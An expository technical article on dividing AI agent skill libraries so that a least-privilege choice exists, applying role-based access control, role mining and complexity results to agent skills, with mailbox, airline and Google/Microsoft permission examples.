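# Dividing agent skill libraries so that a least-privilege choice exists

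## Skills, permissions and roles

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It reads a request, calls a program, looks at the result and calls another. Each operation it can call, such as "send message" or "read file", is a tool. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with tools and scripts, that the agent loads for one kind of task. The set of skills an agent can choose from is its skill library. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the files of a single project.

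Several skills in a library can often do the same task with different permissions. If all of them carry permissions that the task does not need, the agent cannot avoid the excess, however carefully it chooses. Dividing a library so that a narrow enough skill exists is partly an old problem, because designers of corporate computer systems have divided permissions among job roles for some thirty years. Whether the agent then picks that skill is a separate and mostly newer question.

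### What a skill contains

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares the difference between a tool and a skill to that between a system call and a library routine. A tool has a fixed interface and makes no decisions, while a skill adds conditions for when it applies, an order of steps and a stopping point. Unlike a plan, a skill persists after the session ends. As evidence that skills can help, the survey reports that curated skills raised agents' success rate on the SkillsBench benchmark by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

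Agent Skills is an open standard for the skill format, and several agent products read it. Its *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields that must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary text, with no required structure. The directory can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and templates or data.

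The agent reads this material in stages. When a session starts, the host (the application that runs the model) gives the model only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once the model chooses a skill, the whole body of SKILL.md enters its context; the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files follow only if the task requires them. This is usually called progressive disclosure, and it limits how much context a large library uses. However, the model chooses a skill based on a sentence or two, which need not mention permissions. The specification's example of a good description, for a skill that handles PDF files, lists extracting text, filling forms and merging documents but does not mention which files the skill can reach.

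A skill can declare tools in an optional frontmatter field, allowed-tools. An entry such as "Bash(git:*) Read" covers shell commands that begin with "git", plus the tool for reading files. The specification defines the field as an experimental list of "pre-approved" tools, and support for it varies between agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the field removes the confirmation prompt for the listed tools during the turn that invokes the skill. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings, so the name is misleading. To take tools away, an author has to use disallowed-tools, a field that Claude Code adds to the standard. A user can also write deny rules that apply to all skills. When the standard appeared in December 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified" and cited allowed-tools as one example.

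Few skills declare the tools they use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found that, of the 6,061 with readable frontmatter, 770 declared any tools. Of those 770, 59% listed less than the skill's files could do and 39% listed something the files did not need, with some skills doing both. An incomplete list misleads a reviewer but leaves permission prompts in place for whatever it omits, whereas an inflated list turns off prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The count of 770 is reliable because it only requires reading a field. The accuracy figures are less certain because a language model inferred what each skill could do, and the scanner belongs to Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors and had no outside party check the labels.

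### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's reasons apply even when no one is malicious. Fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and reduce the ways privileged programs can interact by mistake. They also leave fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

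In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agent can make bookings, and can cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might withhold that power from reservation agents so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

Suppose a software agent at the reservation desk has to cancel one named passenger's booking. The only skill in its library that can do this, "flight desk", can also print passenger lists. Even if the agent never prints one, it does the job with more privilege than the job requires, because the principle of least privilege concerns what a program could do while it runs. The agent has no better choice. A second skill limited to bookings would give it one, and a skill limited to that passenger's booking would be narrower still.

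Least privilege has little effect without two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles, because a narrow list of permissions restricts nobody if no software checks it. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access unless specified conditions permit it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object.

### Roles

Role-based access control is the standard way for large organisations to put least privilege into practice. Its founding paper, *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), argues that employees in most companies and civilian agencies should not grant access to the data they work with, because they do not own it. Instead, an administrator defines roles such as doctor, pharmacist or teller, gives each role the transactions it involves, and assigns people to roles. A doctor can prescribe but cannot pass that right on to a nurse.

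Their formal version has three rules. A person can carry out a transaction only if they have an active role, a role can be active only if the person is authorised for it, and the transaction is allowed only if the role includes it. Because each rule is an "only if", further limits can be added. For example, a trainee might hold the supervisor role with some of its transactions blocked.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) turned this into the model that most later work assumes. The model has users, roles, permissions and sessions. One table assigns users to roles and another assigns permissions to roles. Both relations are many-to-many, so two roles can share a permission. A user opens a session and activates a subset of their roles, and the session then has every permission that at least one active role includes. A combined proposal by Sandhu, Ferraiolo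 and Kuhn became a US industry standard in 2004, according to the chronology kept by NIST, the federal standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked.

Role activation lets users apply least privilege in their daily work. Someone with a powerful role can leave it off and turn it on only for the tasks that need it. But in the base model the user decides which roles to activate, and a user who activates all of them at login gets no benefit from having narrow roles. Sandhu and colleagues also said plainly that the model cannot enforce least privilege on the person who configures it. A security officer can define roles that are far too broad, and the software will still apply them. Both problems, badly divided bundles of permissions and users who activate more roles than they need, were already apparent in 1996.

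### Skills as roles

Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Treating an agent as a user gives the following correspondence.

| Access control in an organisation | An agent with a skill library |
|---|---|
| User | Agent |
| The user's job | The task |
| Role | Skill |
| Permissions assigned to the role | Permissions the skill makes available once loaded |
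| Activating a role in a session | Loading a skill |

Skills resemble roles most closely in how they are designed. In both cases, someone has to group a large number of permissions into named bundles before knowing exactly who will need what, so that there is a bundle that fits each piece of work. Bundles can overlap, and when two are active at once, their permissions combine. The design problem is harder for agents because tasks are much smaller than jobs. A role must cover everything in a job that lasts for years, while a task may last minutes and need two permissions. A skill as broad as a job can therefore be much too broad for nearly every task it serves.

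Skills are not much like roles in how they are enforced. In an organisation, administrators assign roles and software holds people to them. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice with skills, in which the host gives the model a catalogue of names and descriptions and lets it decide what to load. The 1996 model also lets users choose which roles to activate, but skills lack the limits it places on that choice. A bank teller who activates every role he has still has only a teller's permissions, because someone else drew up the list of roles and the system refuses anything outside it.

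Activating a role also differs from loading a skill in that it adds permissions. Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's first rule, a person with no active role can do nothing beyond logging in, whereas an agent that has loaded no skill can already do everything its session permits. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill gives it standing to direct the agent, but no privilege that the session did not already hold. The skill runs with the files, network access and passwords that the agent already had. Loading it ordinarily adds text and perhaps removes some prompts.

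A skill's instructions do not restrict an agent the way a permission check does. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, separates what a skill declares from the authority to execute it. Naming a capability in a skill's instructions does not grant permission to use it, though a host may consider the declaration when deciding. By the same reasoning, an instruction to touch only the bookings table does not remove the agent's access to other tables. Enforced rules can also leave gaps: when Xia and colleagues applied their own design to two existing agent frameworks, their checks exposed a route through the shell, the general command line, that the rules on file tools did not cover. A list of otherwise narrow tools may therefore give broad access if it includes the shell, and half the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample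 showed evidence of being able to run shell commands.

Deactivating a role also has no exact equivalent for skills. A user who drops a role loses its permissions at once. In Claude Code, a loaded skill's instructions stay in the conversation across later turns, but the pre-approval from allowed-tools and any restriction from disallowed-tools lapse with the user's next message. An agent can therefore keep following a skill after its tool restrictions have lapsed.

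An administrator who defines a role is accountable to the organisation, but a skill's author, who also fills in its allowed-tools field, may be a stranger on a marketplace. Claude Code's documentation warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access, and advises users to review that field before running the agent in a repository that contains skills. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills, which returns the decision to something like an administrator.

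Older research on roles can still inform how to draw the boundaries between skills. But the researchers assumed that a system would hold people to those boundaries, and for skills somebody has to build one. *SkillGuard* proposes a system that checks the agent's actions as it works. *SkillScope* (2026) pursues a similar aim by judging a skill's privileges against the current task.

### Five premises

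The argument for dividing a skill library carefully is that it will lead agents to act with least privilege. This argument depends on five premises.

1. The permissions a task needs can be known before it runs.
2. The library offers a skill, or a combination of skills, that grants those permissions and no others.
3. The agent finds that skill or combination.
4. The agent prefers it to broader skills that would also work.
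5. The runtime, meaning the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, allows only what the chosen skill permits.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn described three steps for ensuring least privilege: identify the user's job, determine the minimum privileges it requires, and restrict the user to those privileges. The first two steps are close to premises 1 and 2, and the third is close to premise 5. Premises 3 and 4 have no counterpart in their list. An employee with two or three assigned roles hardly needs to search for the right one, and the administrator has already ruled out most of the wrong ones. An agent facing hundreds of short skill descriptions has to rule out the wrong skills and find the right one itself.

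At the reservation desk, each premise can fail on its own. The booking may belong to a group, so that cancelling it needs a permission nobody foresaw (premise 1). The library may hold only the broad "flight desk" skill (premise 2). A bookings-only skill may exist, but with a description so vague that the model passes over it (premise 3). The model may identify both skills as suitable and still load the broad one, which is over-privileged selection (premise 4). Or it may load the narrow skill in a session that can still print passenger lists (premise 5). In that last case, the narrow instructions might well keep the agent closer to its task, but nothing would stop it from printing the lists.

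Dividing the library well directly secures only premise 2. It could help or hurt premises 3 and 4, because more and narrower skills give the agent a better option but also more descriptions to confuse. Premise 5 is the responsibility of whoever builds the host. But when the library is the only source of permissions, premise 2 is the one that nothing later in the chain can repair. Even under strict enforcement, an agent that searched perfectly and always preferred narrow skills would still load "flight desk" if the library had nothing smaller. The main alternative is for the runtime to trim permissions to the task, whatever the skill carries. If a runtime could do that reliably, the division of the library would matter much less.

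## What it means for a least-privilege choice to exist

In the reservation desk example, only one skill could cancel a booking, so the agent clearly had no least-privilege choice. A library of several hundred overlapping skills that an agent can also combine needs an exact definition of such a choice and a way to check whether one exists.

### Sufficiency, excess and exact fit

Let the requirement set R(t) be the permissions that task t needs, and let the grant set P(s) be the permissions that skill s makes available once the agent has loaded it. The skill is sufficient for the task if P(s) contains all of R(t). Its excess is the set of permissions in P(s) that are not in R(t). A least-privilege choice is a sufficient skill that would stop being sufficient if it lost any one of its permissions. When the task has only one requirement set, this means that P(s) = R(t).

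Being the narrowest sufficient skill in the library is a weaker condition, which "flight desk" met despite its excess.

An agent can also load several skills for one task. Their permissions then add up, like those of active roles, and the combination is an exact fit if the union of its grant sets equals R(t). Chen and Crampton (2009), in *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control*, gave a quick test for whether such a combination exists, which carries over from roles to skills. The test discards every skill with a permission outside R(t), since no other skill can cancel that excess, and then checks whether the remaining skills together grant everything in R(t). If they do, loading all of them is an exact fit; otherwise, the library has none. The library therefore needs, for each permission in R(t), a skill that grants it and grants nothing outside R(t).

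### A mailbox and a calendar

Suppose an assistant works with six permissions: read messages (M), open attachments (A), save drafts (D), send (S), read the calendar (C) and edit the calendar (E). It has five tasks:

- summarise an attachment, which needs {M,A};
- reply to a message that has an attachment, {M,A,D,S};
- move a meeting, {C,E};
- copy an attached schedule into the calendar, {M,A,C,E};
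- arrange a meeting by email, all six.

The five tasks need 18 permissions in total. A library with a single broad skill grants six permissions per task, or 30 in total, so its excess is 12. The table compares this library with four others. The last column adds a sixth task, "say when I am free", which needs only {C}.

| Library | Excess over five tasks | Loadings over five tasks | Excess with the sixth task |
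|---|---|---|---|
| One broad skill | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Five skills, one per task | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Six skills, one per permission | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| {M,A}, {D,S}, {C,E} | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| {M,A}, {M,A,D,S}, {C,E} | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Single-permission skills fit every possible task, but they take 18 loadings, and each loading adds text to the model's context and another choice the model can get wrong. Task-specific skills need only one loading per task, but six permissions allow 63 different requirement sets, and the library needs a new skill whenever its existing skills don't fit a task. The three skills {M,A}, {D,S} and {C,E} avoid excess permissions with half the loadings of the single-permission library.

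The last row shows that skills can overlap without causing excess. Replacing {D,S} with {M,A,D,S} duplicates two permissions and saves two loadings, because replying to a message now takes one skill. A model might now use this broader skill to summarise an attachment, but the exact fit still exists, so any excess would come from the model's choice.

Neither three-skill library fits the sixth task exactly. In both, the only skill that grants C also grants E, so an agent answering a question about free time could also change the calendar. Fitting all six tasks exactly requires a fourth skill. Starting from {M,A}, {D,S} and {C,E}, the designer can add {C} and keep {C,E}, which takes ten loadings over the six tasks, or split {C,E} into {C} and {E}, which avoids overlap but takes 13 loadings.

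The three-skill division worked for the first five tasks because each task needed either both permissions in a pair or neither. *Mining Domain-Based Policies* (Zhang and Fong, 2023) proves a related result for devices that send messages to one another. Grouping devices with identical access rights gives the smallest correct summary of the access rules. This summary is unique, and a computer can find it quickly from complete records.

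The same idea works for permissions. If each skill groups the permissions that exactly the same tasks need, every task has an exact fit. No coarser division without overlaps can achieve this, because some task would need only part of a merged skill. For example, the task "say when I am free" needs only one of C and E. Finding the smallest exact library is harder when skills can overlap, and is a role-mining problem.

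Zhang and Fong showed that finding the fewest groups becomes NP-complete when the records have gaps. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. A skill designer has a similar gap when they do not know whether a reply will require opening an attachment.

### The user authorization query problem

The same question arises at run time in access control, where it is called the user authorization query problem. A user with several roles wants certain permissions for a session, and the system must work out which roles to activate. *An Efficient Framework for User Authorization Queries in RBAC Systems* (Wickramaarachchi, Qardaji and Li, 2009) gives each request a lower bound, the permissions that the session must have, and an upper bound, the permissions that it may have. When the two bounds coincide, the activated roles must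 grant exactly those permissions. Otherwise the system can look for a set of roles whose permissions stay as close as possible to the lower bound.

The upper bound matters when one extra permission is much worse than another. Suppose a user wants the assistant to draft a reply but not to send it. The lower bound is {M,A,D}, and the upper bound excludes S. No combination of skills from the library {M,A}, {D,S}, {C,E} meets both bounds, because the only skill that can save a draft can also send it.

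The problem also includes separation-of-duty constraints, which forbid certain roles from being active together. An organisation might forbid using {M,A} and {D,S} in the same session, so that an agent that has read a stranger's attachment cannot send mail. The three-skill library can then no longer reply to messages, although its grants still add up to exactly what the task needs.

Without such constraints, Chen and Crampton's test quickly determines whether an exact fit exists. If none does, finding the roles with the least excess is NP-hard. They proved this by reduction from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. They treated each set as a role and each item as a requested permission, then gave each role one extra permission that nobody requested and no other role has. Each activated role therefore adds exactly one excess permission,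 so the roles with the least excess correspond to the fewest sets.

Choosing skills is also difficult because the excess each one adds depends on what else the agent has loaded. Suppose a task needs permissions M and C, and the library contains {M,D}, {C,D}, {M,S} and {C,S}. Each skill includes one permission the task doesn't need. Loading {M,D} with {C,D} gives the agent one excess permission, because both skills include D, while loading {M,D} with {C,S} gives it two. Chen and Crampton therefore suggested recalculating the excess each role would add after every pick, but did not test how close this comes to the optimum.

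*Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2021) shows that the problem stays hard even when no role has more than three permissions and there are no constraints. It is easier if the number of roles is also unlimited and few roles have permissions outside the request, because the running time roughly doubles with each such role, while the other roles add little. By analogy, a skill library is easy to search if few of the relevant skills go beyond the task.

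For agents, the small size of many tasks should help too. A combination with no redundant skills has at most as many skills as the task has permissions. For a task with two permissions, a library of 200 skills offers 20,100 single skills and pairs, which a computer can check almost at once. For a task with six permissions, the same library has about 82 billion combinations of six. *Algorithmic Problems in Access Control* (Mousavi, 2014) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows similarly, as the number of roles raised to roughly the number of requested permissions. Mousavi also proved that, with separation-of-duty constraints, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the least excess unless P = NP.

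Practical results are better than these worst cases suggest. On randomly generated requests, Wickramaarachchi and colleagues' programs handled exact matches in under a second, and a general-purpose logic solver found the least excess in at most a few seconds. They also tested an earlier greedy method, which picks roles one at a time and checks the constraints only at the end. When the goal was least privilege, it chose a forbidden combination in 39% of about 1,000 cases. But Mousavi found that Wickramaarachchi and colleagues' solver encoding mistakenly treated a role as active whenever the session held all its permissions, so the solver could report that no solution existed when one did.

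Using fewer roles can also mean granting more permissions. In Mousavi's example, a user needs permissions for budgets and pay. The Human Resources role covers both but adds hiring and layoffs. Finance and Purchasing together add only invoices, but the user then needs two roles. Chen and Crampton saw no good reason to prefer fewer roles if the permissions are the same. There is a reason to prefer fewer skills, because each additional skill takes up context. When several sets of skills grant exactly the permissions needed, this is a reason to choose the set with the fewest skills. It is a weaker reason to accept excess permissions in order to load one fewer skill.

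### Tasks with more than one minimum

A task that can be done in more than one way can have more than one requirement set. To learn whether a colleague is free on Friday, an agent might read her shared calendar (permission C) or a message in which she mentioned it (permission M). {C} and {M} are both least-privilege choices, because each would be insufficient without its permission and neither contains the other. A least-privilege choice exists if the library exactly fits at least one of these requirement sets. Whether reading mail is worse than reading a calendar depends on what the mailbox and calendar contain, not on the number of permissions.

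The same ambiguity can arise when there is only one route. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined Microsoft and Google's published tables of what each permission allows. The Microsoft data covers Graph, the programming interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, with 919 permissions and 22,305 links between permissions and endpoints (the addresses that a program calls). The Google data covers 23,852 methods, or callable operations, in 517 programming interfaces. One Graph permission or Google scope (Google's term for a permission) often authorises hundreds of operations, so each is more like a role or a skill than like a single permission in the mailbox example.

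Xu represented a task as a set of operations and a grant as a set of scopes or permissions. A grant is sufficient if it authorises every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another if it authorises only part of what the other authorises. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is sufficient. A program then listed every minimal grant for each task. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, for example all the methods that Google groups under one resource. This stage used no language model.

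Some Graph and Google tasks had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. For Graph, the share varied with how an application obtains its access. It was 29.8% of 493 tasks in one mode, 30.7% of 450 in another, and 33.3% of only 24 in the third. For Google, it was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower share to its finer scopes within each service.

Two Google scopes are each sufficient to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. The "bigquery" scope authorises 286 methods, of which 144 change something. A broad read-only scope for Google's cloud platform authorises 565 methods, but only 61 of them change something by Xu's count, which relies on the type of each call. The "bigquery" scope therefore authorises fewer methods overall but more that change something.

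Neither grant is an exact fit, and the same is true of every such case in the study. An exact fit would authorise only the task's operations, so it would be smaller than every other sufficient grant and would be the only minimum. Incomparable minima on a single route therefore always mean that the catalogue has a gap. Xu notes that a vendor could in principle fill it with a new permission that covers only what the competing grants have in common. But a task can have a single minimal grant that is still much too broad, so the 3.2% for Google does not imply that the remaining tasks have an exact fit.

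Competing minima can differ greatly in size. Two minimal ways to edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel authorise 6 and 265 operations. For managing projects in Google's Firebase service, the figures are 248 and 12,247. The typical gap is smaller. Across the distinct sets of competing minima, the median ratio of the widest grant to the narrowest was 2.0 on Google and 3.1 to 3.6 in the two main Graph modes.

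Some gaps are easier to fill than others. In 41% to 67% of the competing pairs, the sharpest contrast Xu found was that the scopes divided the same area differently, so the vendor could add an intermediate permission. In another 28% to 46%, each grant reached services that the other did not, so a replacement would have to span parts of the catalogue that the vendor keeps separate.

These percentages describe the published tables. Xu had no record of what deployed agents ask for, so the share of real requests with the same ambiguity could be higher or lower. The tables also leave out limits on particular resources, such as one folder or one customer. A third collection of interface descriptions produced no incomparable minima in 1,500 tasks, mostly because its security fields record how a program logs in and contain little about what it may do afterwards.

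Xu also gave six leading models a choice of grants for 285 Graph tasks. Each list mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and Xu told the models to pick the one with the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A test that checks only whether the grant was minimal would count nearly all of those choices as correct. The models chose from short lists in which every option worked, so the result covers only the last step of selection, after a deployed agent has found the candidates.

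### What numbered privilege levels hide

A common way to avoid the ambiguity is to give each permission a number and prefer the lower one. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, and FORTIS, a benchmark for over-privileged selection, sorts skills and tools into five levels. Such a scale ranks every pair of grants, even when neither is smaller than the other. This does no harm in a benchmark designed so that each task has a single lowest option, as FORTIS is, but a vendor's catalogue is not designed that way.

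On Graph, both grants had the same Microsoft level in 67.4% of incomparable pairs in one main mode and 74.4% in the other. The levels were also the same in about 61% of the pairs in which one grant was plainly smaller than the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the two kinds of pair tied at almost the same rate. Incomparability therefore explains little of the problem, and four levels are too few to separate most grants that compete for a task.

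For example, an application that needs to list and create the records of which applications may act for users can hold a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11. Microsoft puts both at level 4, so a designer who relied on the level would have no reason to choose the narrower permission.

Google publishes no levels, so Xu reconstructed the FORTIS scale from the names and types of the methods. The reconstructed scale tied 90.7% to 98.7% of the incomparable Google pairs. Xu assigned the labels, so this is not a direct test of FORTIS. When Xu applied the simplest version of the scale to both catalogues, it tied 92.0% of the Google pairs and 89.0% to 92.0% of the Graph pairs. This suggests most of the difference between the two companies' results came from the scales rather than the catalogues.

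Levels lose more information when a skill has several permissions, because the usual method gives the skill the level of its highest permission. Suppose reading the mailbox or calendar is level 1, changing either is level 2 and sending is level 3. A skill with {M,A,D,S} and the broad skill with all six permissions are then both level 3, even though the first is an exact fit for replying to a message and the second has an excess of two.

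A finer scale would separate more grants, but using a single number still requires deciding which risks matter most. Xu compared grants by how many operations they authorise, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the incomparable pairs on Google and for 15.7% and 23.4% in the main Graph modes. Xu recommends reporting all four measures and showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For a skill library, that would mean recording what each skill can reach and change, instead of labelling it "low" or "high".

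### Permissions too coarse to divide

Sometimes no division of skills can produce an exact fit, because the service does not offer a small enough permission. Listing account summaries in Google Analytics takes a single method, but the smallest scopes that authorise it cover 73 and 148 methods. Even if a skill did nothing except list account summaries, the agent's credentials would still work for at least 72 other methods. Reading BigQuery metadata has the same problem on a larger scale.

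The two remaining remedies lie outside the library. The vendor can add a narrower scope, or software between the agent and the service can refuse every call except the one the task needs. Systems such as SkillScope attempt something close to the second. Without either remedy, splitting the skill further makes its description more precise but does not reduce its access.

A coarse permission can also hide an excess, because an exact fit is only as narrow as the permissions available to the designer. In the mailbox example, M allows the agent to read any message, so {M,A} counts as an exact fit for summarising one attachment even though it opens the whole mailbox. If the mail service could restrict access to a single conversation, the requirement set would shrink and the same skill would have an excess.

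## Deriving roles from work and from access records

An organisation that adopts role-based access control can define its roles in two ways. Top-down role engineering examines the work people do and identifies the permissions it requires. Bottom-up role mining uses records of the permissions people already hold to compute roles that would reproduce them. A skill designer can use either method, with tasks in place of people. Both methods rely on premise 1, that someone can know which permissions a task needs before it runs.

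### From scenarios to skills

Coyne (1996) published the earliest outline of the top-down method, the two-page *Role Engineering*. Designers collect users' activities as verb-object pairs, such as "authorize payment", and group the activities that one person would perform. They give each group a name and a description of one or two sentences, much like the frontmatter of a skill. They then remove duplicates, work out the minimal permissions for each candidate role, and simulate users' activities to check that the candidates work.

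*A Scenario-driven Role Engineering Process for Functional RBAC Roles* (Neumann and Strembeck, 2002) expanded the outline into seven steps. The process begins with scenarios, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. Whoever performs a scenario needs the permissions for every action in it, and the paper allows the performer to be an autonomous agent. For the mailbox assistant, the steps would be roughly as follows.

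1. Write the scenarios. "Reply to a message that has an attachment" becomes four actions: read the message, open the attachment, save a draft and send it.
2. Derive the permissions. Each action gives an operation and an object, here M, A, D and S. A catalogue lists each permission once, with links to the scenarios that use it.
3. Identify constraints. For example, the mailbox's owner may want to limit how many messages the assistant can send in a day.
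4. Refine the scenarios. "Arrange a meeting" is too vague, so the designer breaks it into reading the request, checking the calendar, adding the event and sending a reply.
5. Combine scenarios into tasks, and tasks into work profiles. A work profile covers everything that one kind of employee does.
6. Derive a first hierarchy. Each profile becomes a role. A program places a role below any other role that has all its permissions and more, then deletes from the higher role whatever it inherits.
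7. Settle the final roles. Security engineers and people who know the work remove redundant roles and add constraints.

Step 5 doesn't suit agents, because a work profile that joins several tasks gives each task the permissions of the others. The assistant's profile contains all five of its tasks, so its role would be the single broad skill, with an excess of 12. Neumann and Strembeck wrote that their process supports least privilege because a role can have exactly the permissions that its task needs, which is true when the role covers one task.

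A skill designer can avoid this by skipping work profiles and applying step 6 to the tasks. "Summarise an attachment" then sits below "reply". "Reply" inherits M and A and keeps only D and S, while "move a meeting" keeps C and E. The two remaining tasks inherit everything they need. The permissions that remain form the groups {M,A}, {D,S} and {C,E}, which are the three skills in the library without overlaps from the mailbox example.

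The method's weak point is its list of scenarios. After three case studies, including one of a system for patient records, Neumann and Strembeck concluded that designers could hardly ever cover every use of a system, and compared this to the difficulty of testing software completely. The links in the catalogue make it fairly easy to add a missing scenario later. Neumann and Strembeck did not measure how much excess permission their roles granted. According to *Deriving Role Engineering Artifacts*, a number of consulting firms and international projects later adopted the method.

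The top-down method also takes a lot of expert time. Roeckle, Schimpf and Weidinger's *Process-Oriented Approach for Role-Finding to Implement Role-Based Security Administration* describes an attempt at a Siemens division with 60,000 employees. Job descriptions were too vague about access rights to derive roles from, and relying on intuition left gaps in the catalogue of roles. Models of the company's business processes worked better, but experts had to add which systems each function used. By the time of the paper, the project had produced a working demonstration with an initial set of roles. Skill descriptions are often as vague as job descriptions, so they may be an equally poor starting point.

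### Factoring a table of permissions

Role mining replaces most of this labour with computation. Its input is a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission, where 1 means that the user holds the permission and 0 means that they do not. The output is two smaller tables, one that assigns users to roles and one that assigns permissions to roles. Calling the three tables UPA, UA and PA, the aim is

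UPA = UA ⊗ PA,

where ⊗ is the Boolean matrix product. An entry of the product is 1 if at least one of the user's roles includes the permission, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in ordinary multiplication, getting a permission from two roles is the same as getting it from one.

When tasks replace users, each row is a requirement set. The table shows the mailbox example, with one possible factoring in the last column.

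| Task | M | A | D | S | C | E | Skills to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an attachment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {M,A} |
| Reply to a message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {M,A}, {D,S} |
| Move a meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {C,E} |
| Copy a schedule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {M,A}, {C,E} |
| Arrange a meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |

The basic role mining problem is to find the fewest roles that reproduce the table exactly. For tasks and skills, reproducing a row exactly means giving that task an exact fit, so the problem is to find the smallest library that fits every listed task exactly.

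For the mailbox, that library has three skills. To see that two are not enough, consider how an exact fit can supply three particular permissions:

- M for "summarise an attachment" must come from a skill that grants nothing outside {M,A}.
- C for "move a meeting" must come from a skill that grants nothing outside {C,E}.
- D for "reply to a message" must come from a skill that includes D.

No skill can meet two of these conditions. A skill that includes D is too broad for the first two tasks, and a skill that stays within {M,A} cannot grant C. Any exact library therefore has at least three skills, and the table shows that three are enough. By the same reasoning, adding "say when I am free" makes a fourth skill necessary.

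In *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues set out several variants of the role mining problem, which differ in what they hold fixed and what they minimise.

| Variant | Held fixed | Minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An exact match | Number of roles |
| δ-approximate | At most δ entries may differ | Number of roles |
| Minimal noise | Number of roles | Entries that differ |
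| Edge-minimising | An exact match | User-to-role plus role-to-permission assignments |

The edge-minimising variant counts the 1s in the two output tables. For skills, these are the loadings plus the permissions written into each skill. The library {M,A}, {D,S}, {C,E} takes nine loadings and lists six permissions, for a total of 15. If {M,A,D,S} replaces {D,S}, the library takes seven loadings and lists eight permissions, which also totals 15, so the two libraries tie on this measure.

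A more flexible measure, weighted structural complexity, lets the designer choose how heavily to count each part of the design. It is a weighted sum of the number of roles, the entries in each of the two output tables, the links in the role hierarchy, and the permissions given to users directly. A weight of 1 on roles, an infinite weight on direct permissions and 0 on everything else gives the basic problem. For skills, it makes sense to put more weight on loadings, because an agent repeats them every time it does the task, whereas an author lists a skill's permissions once. If each loading counts double, the library with the overlap is better, with a total of 22 against 24 (lower is better).

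### Finding the fewest roles

The basic problem is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, which is whether a given number of roles is enough. Blundo and Cimato (2012), in *Constrained Role Mining*, trace the proof to the set basis problem. The task in set basis is to find, for a given collection of sets, the smallest second collection from which every original set can be formed as a union. If the original sets are requirement sets and the second collection is the library, this is exactly the skill designer's problem. Larry Stockmeyer proved set basis NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve vertex cover, a problem already known to be hard.

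Limiting the size of each role does not make the problem easier in general. Blundo and Cimato proved this by setting the limit to the largest number of permissions any user holds. No useful role exceeds that limit, so the original problem remains. A designer might still want a limit. In the mailbox example, a limit of two permissions per skill would exclude {M,A,D,S} and keep the library without overlaps.

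In *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*, Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008) found that real cases were often much easier to solve than expected from the theory. They treated the table as a network, with a link wherever a user holds a permission. A role corresponds to a biclique, which is a group of users and a group of permissions in which every user is linked to every permission. The smallest set of roles is the smallest set of bicliques that together cover every link.

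Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, built on their method. A biclique is maximal if nothing can be added to it, and some smallest set of roles always consists of maximal bicliques. In terms of tasks and skills, the algorithm works like this:

1. Look for a link that belongs to every maximal biclique containing some other link. Set the first link aside, because the skill that covers the second can cover it too.
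2. Repeat until there is nothing more to set aside. If a remaining link cannot share a biclique with any other, give it a skill of its own.
3. If other links remain, list all the maximal bicliques that cover them.
4. Use an integer-programming solver to choose the fewest bicliques from the list that cover every remaining link.
5. Add each link from step 1 to the skill that covers its partner.

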